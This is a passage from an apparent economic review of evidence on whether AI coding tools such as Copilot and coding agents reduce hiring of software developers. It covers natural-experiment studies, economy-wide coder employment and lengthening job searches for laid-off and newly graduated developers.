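Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, warns against treating these layoffs as proof of automation, since there is little evidence of productivity gains. That is too pessimistic for programming, where several field studies have found gains. But Wilkins is right that a company's explanation for a layoff doesn't show that a machine now does the job.

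The count can also be too low. It leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, so it omits the 6,000 jobs that Meta chose not to fill. Bank of America's finance chief, Alastair Borthwick, told investors that the bank could stop hiring and "let the headcount drift down". Dell reduced its workforce by about 11,000 in its 2026 financial year while expanding its AI business, and described the reduction as "disciplined cost management". For beginners, these omissions are probably more serious than the exaggeration, because most of the decline in their employment has come from reduced hiring.

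Goldman also estimates AI's effect on total employment, including jobs that companies never filled. In June 2026 it put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month, down from 16,000 two months earlier (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*). The loss shrank largely because of data-centre construction, which does little to help unemployed programmers.

### How to tell funding from replacement

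If companies are cutting jobs to pay for AI computing, the deepest cuts should come where capital spending or AI bills are growing fastest relative to revenue. The cuts should also reach departments whose work AI can't do, and understaffing should force companies to drop or delay projects. If AI is replacing engineers, cuts should be deepest where engineers use coding tools most, and output shouldn't fall. Raymond and Dillon found no increase in separations at firms that adopted Copilot, which is evidence against replacement as a cause of layoffs but doesn't show that those firms needed money for AI.

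Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used companies' annual reports from 2016 to 2025 to score how deeply each firm had built AI into its business. They found no significant relationship between that score and capital expenditure, so a proper test of this view could in principle separate the effect of using AI from the effect of spending on it. But they did not examine layoffs, and their score covers all kinds of AI, not just coding tools.

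They also found that fewer than half a dozen firms accounted for the surge in technology companies' capital spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have all had the top score for AI use since 2023, so the biggest spenders are also among the heaviest users. Comparing them with the rest of the index couldn't show whether spending or AI use led to job cuts.

A better test would compare teams inside one of these companies. Every team at Meta faces the same capital budget, but some use AI coding tools much more than others. If layoffs were equally deep in teams that use the tools heavily and teams that don't, replacement by AI would be an unlikely cause. The heavy job losses among Meta's engineers fit either explanation, because engineers are expensive as well as exposed to AI, and a company that only wanted to save money might also start with them.

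Construction delays could provide another test of this view. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late. A delay like this changes how much a company spends without changing how well AI writes code. If companies regularly hired more engineers when deliveries were late, that would be good evidence that computing and payroll compete for the same money. However, $5 billion is probably too little to change Microsoft's hiring.

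Layoffs made to pay for computing could hurt beginners by increasing competition for jobs, even though companies have no obvious reason to single out beginners, who cost less than experienced engineers. American companies hired only about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026. If one large company laid off 10,000 engineers in the United States and all of them looked for similar work, hiring them all would take up almost 9% of a year's hiring at that rate. Most of them would have more experience than a new graduate.

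## Whether adopting AI coding tools reduces hiring

Two teams have studied whether AI coding tools reduce hiring by comparing firms that bought GitHub Copilot with firms that didn't. Between them, they found both increases and decreases in hiring.

Baird, Carpanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers*, found that companies with Copilot were 3% to 5% more likely to hire a software engineer in a given month, mainly because they took on more beginners. The researchers work for LinkedIn and GitHub, both owned by Microsoft, and tracked tens of thousands of companies over six years, according to Probabl's *How AI coding assistants are reshaping enterprise demand for skills*. In a simple comparison, Raymond and Dillon found that technical hiring was 5.1% lower after firms adopted Copilot, but technical headcount was 1.8% higher.

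### Why adopters are a poor comparison

The firms that bought Copilot were already larger and growing faster than other firms before it went on sale. In September 2022, those that would buy it by mid-2025 had 10,754 employees on average, compared with 4,218 at the rest. Their workforces had grown by 10.5% over the previous year, about twice as fast as those of the other firms.

If a firm grew fast before adopting an AI coding tool, the tool can appear both to reduce hiring and to increase the number of developers, even if it does nothing. Suppose a firm with 1,000 developers loses 200 a year. In a boom year it hires 400 and ends up with 1,200. It then buys Copilot and hires only the 200 a year it needs to replace those who leave. Its hiring has halved since the purchase, but it still has more developers than it averaged during the boom.

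Changing the start date doesn't resolve the contradiction. When Raymond and Dillon compared adopters with non-adopters before and after ChatGPT's release, adopters' hiring fell by 10.1% relative to non-adopters', and their technical headcount rose by 6.7%. The contradiction also remains after adjusting the first comparison for industry and firm size, with hiring 2.9% lower and headcount 2.3% higher. A study that finds only that AI adopters are growing, or hiring less, is therefore weak evidence about AI's effect on hiring.

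### Contract reviews as a natural experiment

A fair test of whether Copilot reduces hiring has to compare firms that got it at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Raymond and Dillon found such a reason in how large companies buy software.

All 5,414 firms in the panel already paid for GitHub Enterprise, a service for storing and reviewing code. Each firm meets GitHub's sales staff about once a year to review its contract. Copilot's company version went on sale in January 2023 as a separate product. A large firm needs approval from its lawyers, security staff and purchasing department to buy a new tool, and a scheduled contract review already brings these people together. A firm with a review in February 2023 therefore had an easy opportunity to buy Copilot months before a firm with a review in November.

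The two economists used the review dates that GitHub had on file in December 2022, before the product launched. They compared firms whose review date had arrived with firms still waiting for theirs, in the same calendar months. Both groups faced the same interest rates and weak job market, so neither condition can explain a difference between the groups unless it affected them differently.

This method works only if reviews affect which firms buy Copilot, which economists call the first stage. Six months after a review, firms were 8.6 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for one, and after a year the gap was about 20 points. Firms don't seem to have timed their purchases in anticipation of a review. In the months before one, about 4% of the firms without Copilot bought it each month, and the rate jumped only in the month of the review.

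Firms with early and late reviews were similar in their hiring rates, industries and mix of staff, but firms with early reviews tended to be bigger because GitHub's sales teams had pursued the largest accounts early in the calendar year. Allowing for separate hiring trends by size and industry barely changes the main result.

### From 55 hires to 51, and to 39

Before Copilot, the average firm hired about 55 technical workers a quarter. The estimates imply that a year after a review, a firm that would otherwise have hired about 55 hires about 51.

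That figure averages over all firms with a review, but in the quarterly data the review changed the decision to buy Copilot at only about 21.5% of firms. The others would have bought it anyway or still hadn't bought it. If reviews affect hiring only through Copilot, the entire decline came from the firms that changed their decision, so their average decline must be much larger than the average across all firms.

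To find out how large, Raymond and Dillon divide the effect of reviews on hiring by their effect on adoption. This is the Wald ratio. In logarithms, which economists use to measure proportional changes, it is

−0.073 / 0.215 = −0.34.

That is a 29% fall, from 55 hires a quarter to 39. It applies only to firms that adopted because of the review, and may not hold for enthusiasts who bought Copilot at once.

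The table converts the quarterly estimates into percentages. The last column gives the range of effects consistent with the data at the 95% level.

| Outcome four quarters after review | All firms with a review | Firms that adopted because of it | 95% range for those firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical workers hired | −7% | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers hired | −10% | −40% | −72% to +1% |
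| Experienced software engineers hired | −3% | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers hired | +5% | +24% | −22% to +122% |
| Technical workers leaving | +3% | +17% | −28% to +89% |

The ranges are very wide, and the one for technical hiring includes zero. The evidence that reviews lower hiring is somewhat stronger than the evidence for the 29% figure. In the monthly data, technical hiring is a statistically significant 7.6% lower twelve months after a review. So Copilot probably reduced hiring at these firms, but 29% is only a rough estimate of how much.

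### Testing for other causes

Raymond and Dillon found no significant effect on hiring or departures when they pretended that each firm's software contract review had happened a year earlier, before Copilot was on sale. They ran this test because a firm might review its contracts around the time it sets its hiring budget, and hiring would then fall after reviews with or without Copilot.

This placebo test offers limited reassurance because it covers only two quarters of follow-up, while the real decline appears mainly in the third and fourth. After two quarters, technical hiring is about 3% lower following the pretend reviews and 5% lower following the real ones, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The test is more reassuring for junior software engineers, whose hiring didn't fall after the pretend reviews.

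Hiring of accountants is a better check, because nearly every firm in the panel employs some, and a company-wide hiring freeze or budget cut should reduce their hiring too. Accountant hiring didn't fall after reviews.

Departures of technical staff did not rise detectably, and the monthly estimates rule out an increase of more than about 12% across all firms with a review. Firms adjusted by hiring fewer people, as they did with young workers in the payroll records.

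Technical headcount was 1.6% lower after a year, a difference that is not statistically significant. But the average firm employs 823 technical workers and hires about 18 a month, so a 7.6% cut in hiring means roughly 16 fewer hires in a year, or 2% of the technical workforce. An effect that small is hard to detect in one year, so the headcount result is not evidence against the fall in hiring.

Technical job postings fell by 14%, a result on the edge of statistical significance, while the time they stayed open didn't change detectably. Firms probably wanted fewer people, because if they had wanted scarce AI specialists and failed to find them, their vacancies should have stayed open longer.

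### Junior jobs that consist mostly of coding

The decline of about 40% in hiring of junior software engineers is the figure most relevant to beginners. Revelio Labs, which builds employment records largely from LinkedIn profiles, counts interns, trainees and early-career workers as junior, so the group is broader than new graduates. On average, junior software engineers in the panel had finished their bachelor's degree 4.8 years before starting the job, compared with 8.7 years for experienced ones.

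If Copilot caused the decline, hiring should have fallen most in jobs that involve the most coding. Raymond and Dillon had Claude read descriptions of jobs that began between 2018 and 2022 and estimate how much of each job consisted of work Copilot could help with, such as writing, testing and debugging code. The share was 47% for software engineers, 36% for application developers, 33% for data engineers and 22% for quality assurance engineers. It was lower for infrastructure and cybersecurity engineers, and 5% for design engineers, who mostly work on hardware and other physical products.

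Junior hiring fell in jobs that involve a lot of coding. The estimates for junior hiring are negative in the four most code-heavy jobs and positive in the other four, while experienced hiring has no such pattern. Across all experience levels, jobs with more coding did not lose significantly more hires than other jobs.

Within the same firm and the same kind of job, the ratio of junior to experienced hires fell by 15.5% more in code-heavy jobs than in others, a statistically significant difference. This is the most persuasive result in the study, because a general freeze on junior hiring would also have reduced the number of junior infrastructure engineers, and a cut to the software budget would also have reduced hiring of experienced engineers. The result doesn't depend on comparing the table's two imprecise figures for junior and experienced engineers.

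Part of the effect on people starting out is a change in which jobs they are hired for. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into the four code-heavy jobs. The estimates imply that adoption reduces this share to 52%.

Raymond and Dillon use a simple identity to narrow down the reasons. The number of workers a firm needs in a given job is

L = mT / a,

where T is the total amount of software work the firm does, m is the share that goes to that job, and a is how much of it each worker gets through. If Copilot leads a firm to take on more projects, T rises and every job benefits in proportion. T therefore can't explain why junior hiring fell relative to experienced hiring inside the same firm. Either juniors' productivity rose more, or senior engineers kept work that they used to pass down.

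The two economists can't tell which, because they observe only who works where. They also can't tell whether managers had seen productivity gains or merely expected them. The difference matters because a manager who cut junior hiring expecting gains that never came could reverse the decision.

### A higher bar for experienced engineers

Firms kept hiring experienced software engineers in similar numbers but became choosier. In the third and fourth quarters after a review, new hires for these jobs had about 1.3 more years of potential experience (years since their bachelor's degree) and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to hold a graduate degree. The education and experience of junior hires didn't change detectably.

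Westby and colleagues found employers asking for more experience in 2023, but couldn't rule out that firms were simply taking advantage of a large pool of applicants. Firms with earlier contract reviews raised their experience requirements more than firms still waiting for a review, even though both could choose from the same applicants, so a weak job market alone doesn't explain the difference.

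Stable experienced hiring is also limited reassurance for job seekers, because the total includes internal moves, such as a firm's own engineers taking up new positions. Hiring from outside fell by about 13% for experienced software jobs and about 9% for junior ones. The difference is well within the margin of error, but the estimates give no reason to think that a senior engineer applying from another company was better protected than a junior one.

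The two economists also looked for a shift to India, the most common offshore location for the panel's technical staff. Copilot could have made it easier for engineers there to work with unfamiliar code, or it could have automated the well-defined tasks that firms tend to send abroad. A year after a review, the estimated fall in technical hiring was about 6% in India and 3% in firms' home countries. There is no sign that Copilot moved jobs to India, but the study could easily have missed a shift, because the Indian estimate is compatible with a fall or a rise of more than a third.

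### How much of the hiring slump Copilot explains

Between 2022 and 2024, average technical hiring in the panel fell 29%, from 55.3 people a quarter to 39.2. By coincidence, Raymond and Dillon estimate almost the same fall for a firm that adopted Copilot because of its review. Copilot doesn't explain the whole decline in the panel, because roughly half the firms still didn't have it in 2024, and hiring also fell at firms that never bought it.

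How much Copilot does explain depends on which firms the estimates apply to, so the two economists make the calculation in three ways.

| Assumption | Hires lost per firm each quarter | Share of the fall due to Copilot | Share left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm cuts hiring by the average effect of a review | 1.7 | 10% | 90% |
| Only the adopters that needed a review to adopt cut hiring | 3.1 | 19% | 81% |
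| All adopters cut hiring as much as those firms did | 8.1 | 51% | 49% |

The claim that an economy-wide contraction accounts for at least half of the fall is based on the 49% in the last row, rounded up. In the first two rows, the share left to other causes is much larger.

A figure between the second and third rows seems most plausible. The second row assumes that Copilot had no effect on firms keen enough to buy it without waiting for a review, which is hard to believe. The third assumes that it affected them as much as the others. Those firms may have cut hiring less, because they used the tool to take on more projects, or more, because they relied on it more heavily, so the true figure could exceed 51%. All three figures are also uncertain because they rely on the original estimates, which don't exclude zero.

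The "economy-wide" share of the decline is whatever the study doesn't attribute to Copilot adoption. It includes the effects of higher interest rates, the correction after the hiring boom and the tax change, which the study can't separate. It also includes any effect of AI that didn't depend on buying Copilot, such as a firm hiring fewer juniors because its chief executive had read about AI or because data centres had absorbed the budget. Still, the decline was already under way in March 2022, long before Copilot could have contributed, so it is safe to assume that much of this share was a general contraction.

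### Coders in the whole economy

Using data on American workers as a whole, Crane and Soto find that employment of coders grew by 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 1% a year afterwards. In the industries that rely most on coders, their employment had been growing by about 6% a year but has been flat since late 2022.

Some of that slowdown could reflect trouble in the industries that employ coders. If banks and software contractors shrink, they need fewer workers of all kinds, including coders. To remove this effect, Crane and Soto calculate how fast coder employment would have grown if it had kept pace with other jobs in the same industries.

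They first measure employment growth in each industry, excluding coders. They then average these rates, weighting each industry by its share of all coders. For example, half of coders might work for banks and half for contractors. If banks' other staff grows by 2% and contractors' shrinks by 4%, coder employment should fall by 1%. If it actually falls by 3%, the remaining 2 percentage points are specific to coders.

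Controlling for conditions in coders' industries reduces the slowdown from 3.9 points a year to 3.2, so those conditions explain less than a fifth of it. When Crane and Soto ran the same test on the fifth of workers least exposed to AI, they found no significant change in most versions. Excluding data from 2022 and 2023 raises the estimate for coders to 4.4 points.

This need not conflict with the finding that economy-wide causes explain at least half of the fall in hiring, because the two studies break down the slump differently. Raymond and Dillon separate the effect of Copilot from all other causes, while Crane and Soto separate what happened to coders from what happened to their industries. The 3 points include the effect of anything that hurt coders more than their colleagues, whether or not it was AI.

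Higher interest rates could well have reduced coding jobs more than other jobs in the same industry. The control assumes that a shock to an industry shrinks all its jobs in proportion. But when borrowing becomes expensive, a bank may cancel a new app while keeping its branches open, so it loses coders but not cashiers. The loss then appears specific to coders, even though an industry-wide shock caused it. The 2022 tax change raises the same problem because it applied to developers' salaries in every industry. Crane and Soto find a similar slowdown outside the industries that do most software research, which they consider somewhat reassuring, but they accept that the question is open.

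The timing is ambiguous too. On a graph, the gap between actual coder employment and the level implied by industry growth clearly widens only in mid-2024, which is consistent with AI having a gradual effect as it improved. But a statistical test for sudden changes in the series identifies June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. The two economists suspect that the test is combining the end of the pandemic and the arrival of AI into a single date.

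The result also depends on who counts as a coder. Making the group a quarter larger or smaller leaves most estimates negative, but about half lose statistical significance.

### Why slower growth is compatible with record numbers

The number of American software developers is probably at a record high, but that could be true even if growth had slowed by 3 or 4 percentage points a year. If coder employment stood at 100 in November 2022 and grew by 1% a year, it would reach a record 103 three years later. At the old rate of 4.9%, it would have reached 115. Record employment therefore doesn't prove that AI hasn't hurt developers, though many people take it as proof.

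Crane and Soto calculate from their figure of 3 points that the United States would have about 500,000 more coding jobs if the occupation-specific slowdown had not happened. They warn that this does not mean 500,000 people were put out of work. Most of the people who would have held those jobs presumably took other ones. Some may be managers or analysts who now write code with AI but don't count as coders. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the method doesn't capture self-employment, so some may have started businesses.

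The history of bank tellers shows another gap in the estimate. Cash machines took over much of tellers' work, yet the number of tellers in the United States stayed roughly flat from about 1980 because banks opened more branches. Crane and Soto applied their method to tellers and found a large negative shock, since tellers became a much smaller share of a growing industry. That finding is correct, but the method doesn't count the branches that cash machines made affordable as a benefit of the machines. Likewise, if AI makes software cheap enough for the industries that employ coders to expand, the 3-point estimate will leave out that benefit.

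The size of the slowdown also depends on the baseline. Growth of 4.9% a year was much faster than the roughly 1.3% for private employment overall, and it may not have been sustainable. Coder employment is still fairly close to its 2016–2019 trend, and total employment in the industries that rely most on coders is about where their pre-pandemic growth would predict. Part of the slowdown may therefore be a return to normal after the boom.

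A very rough comparison suggests that the two studies' estimates are compatible in size, although one counts hires at large firms and the other counts workers across the country. At the average firm, which has 823 technical workers, the three estimates of hires lost to Copilot would slow annual headcount growth by about 0.8, 1.5 and 3.9 percentage points. The 3 points that Crane and Soto found are within that range. This doesn't show that AI caused all 3 points, since the studies cover different employers and occupations.

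### Smaller firms and the wider market

On average, the firms in Raymond and Dillon's panel employ 8,284 people and are 47 years old. A start-up with ten engineers can reorganise much faster, and it may use cheaper coding to build more products and hire more people. The results also cover only the first year after a review.

The study also doesn't measure what happened to the market as a whole. A graduate whom one firm turned down may have found a job at a smaller company, in which case total employment fell by less than the firm's hiring did. If that graduate instead went to a firm in the panel that was still waiting for its review, the comparison would exaggerate Copilot's effect, because hiring would fall in one group and rise in the other. On the other hand, adopters may have taken business from competitors, and the study would not count the jobs lost there.

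Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot. This might bias the results, but the direction is hard to judge. A fall in junior hiring is bad publicity for Microsoft, but a finance director may see it as a reason to buy Copilot.

### Whether coding agents have changed the picture

A more serious limit is that the data end in June 2025, before coding agents reached most large companies. The business version of Claude Code, for example, came out in August 2025. During the study, Copilot mainly completed code as developers typed and answered their questions in a chat window.

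Coding agents have since spread widely. An October 2026 census of 22,854 popular code projects found that 26.3% contained written instructions for agents, as did 59.6% of the 89 most popular (*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026)).

Coding agents also do more than earlier tools. Demirer and colleagues found a 180% rise in saved code changes across all three generations of tools, and automatic completion accounts for only 40 percentage points of it. If Copilot affected hiring by speeding up typing, agents could have a larger effect and reach more senior jobs. But the study found much smaller gains in finished software, so hiring need not fall in proportion to the extra code.

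In the best firm-level evidence that reaches into this period, however, heavy spending on AI was followed by higher employment. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked employment records up to February 2026 to the AI bills of 21,559 American firms, all customers of Ramp, which provides corporate cards and payment software. Over the two years after adoption, firms that spent the most on AI per employee had 10.2% more staff than similar firms that hadn't adopted yet. They also had 12% more entry-level staff, about 7% more engineers and 6% more entry-level engineers. Light spenders saw no significant change.

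Comparing early adopters with later ones is better than comparing them with firms that never adopt, but it doesn't solve the selection problem. Heavy spenders' total headcount differed significantly from the comparison group's in three of the eleven months checked before adoption. The estimated gain in headcount also grows to about 57% after two years, although that figure is imprecise. These firms initially spent about $34 a month per employee on AI, which seems too little to have caused that much growth.

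The definition of a heavy spender may be part of the problem. Kharazian and colleagues divide a firm's AI bill in the first three months after adoption by its headcount just before adoption. A start-up that has just raised money and hires ten people in those months will buy licences for them too, so it looks like a heavy spender partly because it is growing.

The study is still useful because its heavy AI spenders average about 27 employees, and the Copilot panel leaves out most firms that small. Given its results, a collapse in junior hiring at such firms is unlikely. But the study counts all AI spending together, so it can't isolate the effect of coding agents, and many of its observations come from before those agents were common.

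Executives don't expect large changes either. The Atlanta Fed (2026) reported that 78% of firms in its survey use AI. Their executives saw little effect on employment so far and expected AI to lower headcount by 1.2% over three years. However, the forecast covers every occupation, so junior developer jobs could still fall sharply.

Determining convincingly whether adopting AI agents reduces hiring would require another natural experiment. Raymond and Dillon point out that their method could provide one, because software companies also sell new AI products and larger usage allowances through contracts with scheduled reviews. The firms to study would be those whose reviews came up soon after agents went on sale.

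## How long laid-off developers are out of work

Firms that adopted Copilot hired fewer people but don't seem to have laid more people off. Slower hiring means a longer search for developers who lose their jobs, though those who keep theirs may hardly notice it.

### Why slower hiring lengthens unemployment

The job-finding rate is the share of unemployed people who find work in a given month. If it is 30%, and everyone has the same chance every month, the average search lasts 1/0.3, or 3.3 months, and the share of people still searching after six months is 0.7^6, or 12%. If the rate falls by a third, to 20%, the average search lasts five months and the share still searching after six months more than doubles, to 26%.

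Unemployment rises too, even if layoffs don't. Let s be the share of employed workers who lose their jobs each month, f the job-finding rate and u the unemployment rate. Unemployment settles at the level where the flow of people losing jobs, s(1 − u), equals the flow of people finding them, fu. Solving for u gives

u = s / (s + f).

The table shows the results when 1% of workers lose their jobs each month.

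| Monthly job-finding rate | Average search | Still searching after six months | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 months | 12% | 3.2% |
| 25% | 4.0 months | 18% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 5.0 months | 26% | 4.8% |

### The fall in job-finding rates since 2023

The first two rows match what happened in the United States. Between January 2023 and January 2026, the job-finding rate of unemployed Americans fell from 30% to 25%, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Job-Finding Anomalies of the Current Expansion* (2026). Among college-educated people, the rate fell by 30%, nearly as much as the drop from the first row to the last. People who hadn't finished high school became more likely to find work.

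The recent pattern is unusual. When the job-finding rate fell by 45% between 2006 and 2009, a period that includes the worst recession in decades, people at every level of education suffered. The San Francisco Fed suggests several possible reasons for the recent pattern, including cuts at technology companies and government contractors and early effects of AI.

Richmond Fed economists Borovičková and Macaluso (2026), in *The Ins and Outs of Long-Term Unemployment*, found that long-term unemployment rose almost entirely because people left unemployment more slowly. Layoffs explain very little of the rise, since the flow of workers from jobs into unemployment stayed low. They also found that exits slowed most among people who had already been out of work for at least 27 weeks.

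The long-term unemployed made up 20.4% of all unemployed people in May 2025 and 27.5% a year later, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026). The share was still 27.1% in September, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed people by duration of unemployment* (2026). If every unemployed person had the same 25% chance of finding work each month, the share would be only about 18%. The actual share is higher because people who find work easily leave unemployment first, and those who remain have below-average chances.

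### Whether the fall is larger in jobs exposed to AI

Job-finding rates have fallen most since 2023 for workers in occupations exposed to AI, according to *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026). The most exposed group includes computer programmers, financial analysts and engineers. Before 2023, people in more and less exposed occupations left unemployment at rates that rose and fell together.

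Many experienced developers have stable work histories. The job-finding rate for people with such histories fell by 13 percentage points between November 2022 and September 2025, compared with 2 points for people who are strongly attached to the labour market but lose jobs more often.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Federal Reserve Board economists Ahn and Carollo (2026) single out a group closer to developers, made up of workers in exposed occupations whose industries often ask for AI skills in job advertisements. The group includes software developers at computer services firms, along with lawyers and accountants. Since language models arrived, its job-finding rate has fallen more than other workers' rates, while its job-loss rate has hardly diverged from theirs. Kaymak also found longer searches but no faster job loss in exposed occupations.

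This is good evidence that slower hiring is the main problem, but weaker evidence that AI caused it. In many of the industries where employers ask for AI skills, they also over-hired in 2021. Ahn and Carollo control for industry and market tightness in part of their analysis, but a slump that began in technology firms after 2022 could still look partly like an effect of AI. They also see recent signs of recovery in this group's job-finding rate.

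AI exposure can't account for the whole national decline in job-finding. Richmond Fed economists Borovičková and Macaluso calculate in *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026) that workers in less exposed occupations account for about half of the fall since mid-2023.

### How quickly laid-off tech workers found jobs in 2022

Most developers who lost their jobs in 2022 found new ones quickly. Revelio Labs calculated that 79% of laid-off software engineers had a new job within three months, compared with 72% of laid-off tech workers (Thier, 2022, *Big Tech workers, from Meta to Amazon, had a horrible year*).

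A survey by the job site ZipRecruiter also put the figure for tech workers at 79%, but it is much less reliable. It covered only people who had started a new job between April and October 2022, so it missed everyone still looking. Suppose a company lays off 100 people, of whom 60 find work within three months, 16 find it later, and 24 are still looking. A survey of the 76 who found work would show that 79% of them did so within three months, although only 60% of the original group did.

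Even on ZipRecruiter's measure, laid-off tech workers were slightly slower than average to find new jobs. The figure for all jobs was 83%, according to TechRadar's *Laid-off tech workers are finding new jobs pretty quickly*.

### Search length in 2025 and 2026

The official statistics on search length don't list developers separately. In 2025, the median unemployed person from a professional occupation had been looking for work for 9.5 weeks, compared with 9.9 weeks for all unemployed people, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployed people by occupation, industry, and duration of unemployment*. Professional occupations include nurses and teachers as well as developers. The median was 12.5 weeks for people from the information industry, which includes software publishers, film studios and newspapers.

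These medians can't be compared directly with the 2022 figures, because they count only the weeks people have searched so far. If someone lost a job a week ago, their search is counted as one week, even if it eventually lasts a year.

A survey of displaced workers who had held their lost jobs for at least three years allows a better comparison over time. Displaced workers are people who lost jobs because their employer closed, moved, ran short of work or abolished their position. In January 2024, 9.4% of those from professional occupations were unemployed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Long-tenured displaced workers by occupation of lost job and employment status* (2024). Two years later, 20.4% were, according to the bureau's *Worker Displacement* (2026). The share back in work fell from 71.9% to 65.1%, though that change is small enough to be due to chance.

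The results differ by industry. Of the workers displaced from professional and technical services, which include software contractors, 31.0% were unemployed in January 2026. Of those displaced from the information industry, only 8.1% were, but that estimate represents 108,000 people nationwide and comes from a small sample. Including people who had held their jobs for less than three years raises the information figure to 18.9%.

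The survey also casts some doubt on the claim that layoffs haven't risen, because the number of long-serving professional workers who lost their jobs grew from 494,000 in 2021–2023 to 629,000 in 2023–2025. Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed Hiring Lab, told CIO Dive that the overall risk of becoming unemployed has not increased much, but layoffs have hit technology workers harder than other professionals. Some of the rise in the unemployed share may therefore come from people who lost their jobs recently and haven't had long to look for work.

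Unemployment can be low even when laid-off workers take a long time to find jobs. The rate among technology workers was 3.5% in April 2026, below the national 4.3%, according to figures from the trade association CompTIA that Channel Dive reported. By the earlier formula, a rate of 3.5% could mean that each month 1.1% of workers lose their jobs and 30% of the unemployed find one, or that 0.7% lose their jobs and only 20% find one.

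The state unemployment claims that Frank and colleagues studied have a similar weakness. The share of workers claiming benefits depends on both how many people lose jobs and how long they claim. Most states stop regular benefits after 26 weeks, so a developer who searches for eight months disappears from the data after about six. Computing claims have stayed level since late 2022, which is some reassurance about layoffs, but searches that outlast benefits could have grown longer without raising claims.

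As a rough estimate, if 79% of software engineers found work within three months in 2022, their monthly job-finding rate was about 41%. If that rate had since fallen by 30%, as it did for college-educated workers generally, it would now be about 28%. At that rate, about 63% would find work within three months, and the average search would take about 3.5 months, up from about 2.5.

The true increase could well be larger. American firms hired fewer than half as many software engineers in the year to April 2026 as in 2022, although many of those hires were people moving straight from another job. Developers can also shorten a search by taking a worse job. Revelio Labs found that people who changed jobs within the tech industry after the boom moved to less prestigious companies than those who switched during it. Junior workers were more likely than experienced ones to leave the industry.

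### Graduates looking for a first job

Frank and colleagues used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to measure how long new graduates took to start their first job. Before ChatGPT, graduates who went into occupations highly exposed to AI found jobs faster than their classmates. In the full data, those who graduated in 2023 and 2024 took longer.

But that reversal arose because the job records stop in December 2024, so the researchers could follow recent graduates for less time than earlier ones. When they counted only jobs that began within 12 months, 2023 graduates entering exposed occupations again found work faster than their classmates, by about as much as before the pandemic. The researchers could follow 2024 graduates for only six months and found no significant difference among them.

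Computing graduates may still have struggled. The comparison leaves out anyone who hadn't found a job, and it counts a graduate who wanted to be a developer but became a shop assistant as having entered a less exposed occupation. Graduates from 2021 and 2022 were also less likely than earlier ones to get highly exposed jobs, but that drop began before ChatGPT was released, and there was a similar drop for well-paid jobs of all kinds.

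Across the economy, young people outside the labour force, including students, have also found it harder to get a job. Their monthly chance of starting one fell by 20% at ages 16 to 24 and by 16% at ages 25 to 34 between 2023 and 2026, according to the San Francisco Fed. The chance barely changed for older people.

### What happened to workers displaced by earlier technologies

A layoff can reduce someone's income for years after they find another job. In April 2026, Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels published a study of people whose occupations had shrunk since 1980 because of new technology. They followed more than 20,000 Americans, some born in the 1950s and 1960s and others in the 1980s (described in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*).

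People who lost jobs in these occupations took about a month longer to find work than people who lost jobs in more stable ones. When they returned to work, their drop in real earnings was also more than 3% larger. Mei and Rindels attribute this mainly to people taking more routine jobs, because the technology that eliminated their old jobs had also made their skills less valuable elsewhere.

Over the ten years after a job loss, the real earnings of workers displaced by technology grew by nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who never lost a job, and by 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. For example, if earnings grew by 20% among people who never lost a job, they would have grown by about 15% among other displaced workers and about 10% among those displaced by technology.

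The effect was worse during recessions, when losing a job to technology added about three more weeks of unemployment, relative to other displaced workers. It also raised the risks of becoming unemployed again and of leaving the labour force by about 5 percentage points each.

Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much in earnings over the decade as other technology-displaced workers, because they changed occupations more easily. This is encouraging for a developer laid off at 28, but less relevant to a graduate who has never had a programming job, since the study followed people who had lost jobs. Workers who retrained within three years had about 2 percentage points more wage growth over the decade, though this may be partly because people who choose to retrain are more ambitious or better able to afford it.

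These estimates cover earlier technologies and many occupations, so none of them measures what happens to developers displaced by AI. The study selected occupations in which employment had fallen steeply, while the number of American software developers has probably grown since 2022. A laid-off developer may therefore find more openings in the same occupation than a typist did in the 1980s. But AI could simultaneously affect several of the occupations that developers would naturally move into, such as data analysis.

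Even workers displaced for other reasons now have more trouble matching their old pay. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' displacement survey, 49% of re-employed full-time workers earned at least as much in January 2026 as in their lost job, down from 62% two years earlier.

### Whether AI-written applications slow hiring

Job seekers can use AI to write applications in seconds, and some also let it submit them. Employers may then receive so many applications that they struggle to find good candidates. But more applications per job don't necessarily mean longer job searches.

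When developers send more applications, the average job search gets longer only if firms respond by filling fewer jobs or taking more time to fill them. Suppose 100 developers are looking for work and firms fill ten jobs a month. If each developer sends ten applications, every job gets 100. If each sends 50, every job gets 500 and each application's chance of success falls from 1% to 0.2%, but ten developers still find work each month.

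Developers who send fewer applications than others are less likely to find work. Suppose half the developers send 50 applications each and the other half send ten, and firms choose at random. The first group gets five-sixths of the jobs. If firms hire 10% of all these developers each month, those in the first group have about a 17% chance of finding work that month, compared with 3% for the others. Everyone therefore has a reason to automate their applications, even though doing so creates no extra jobs.

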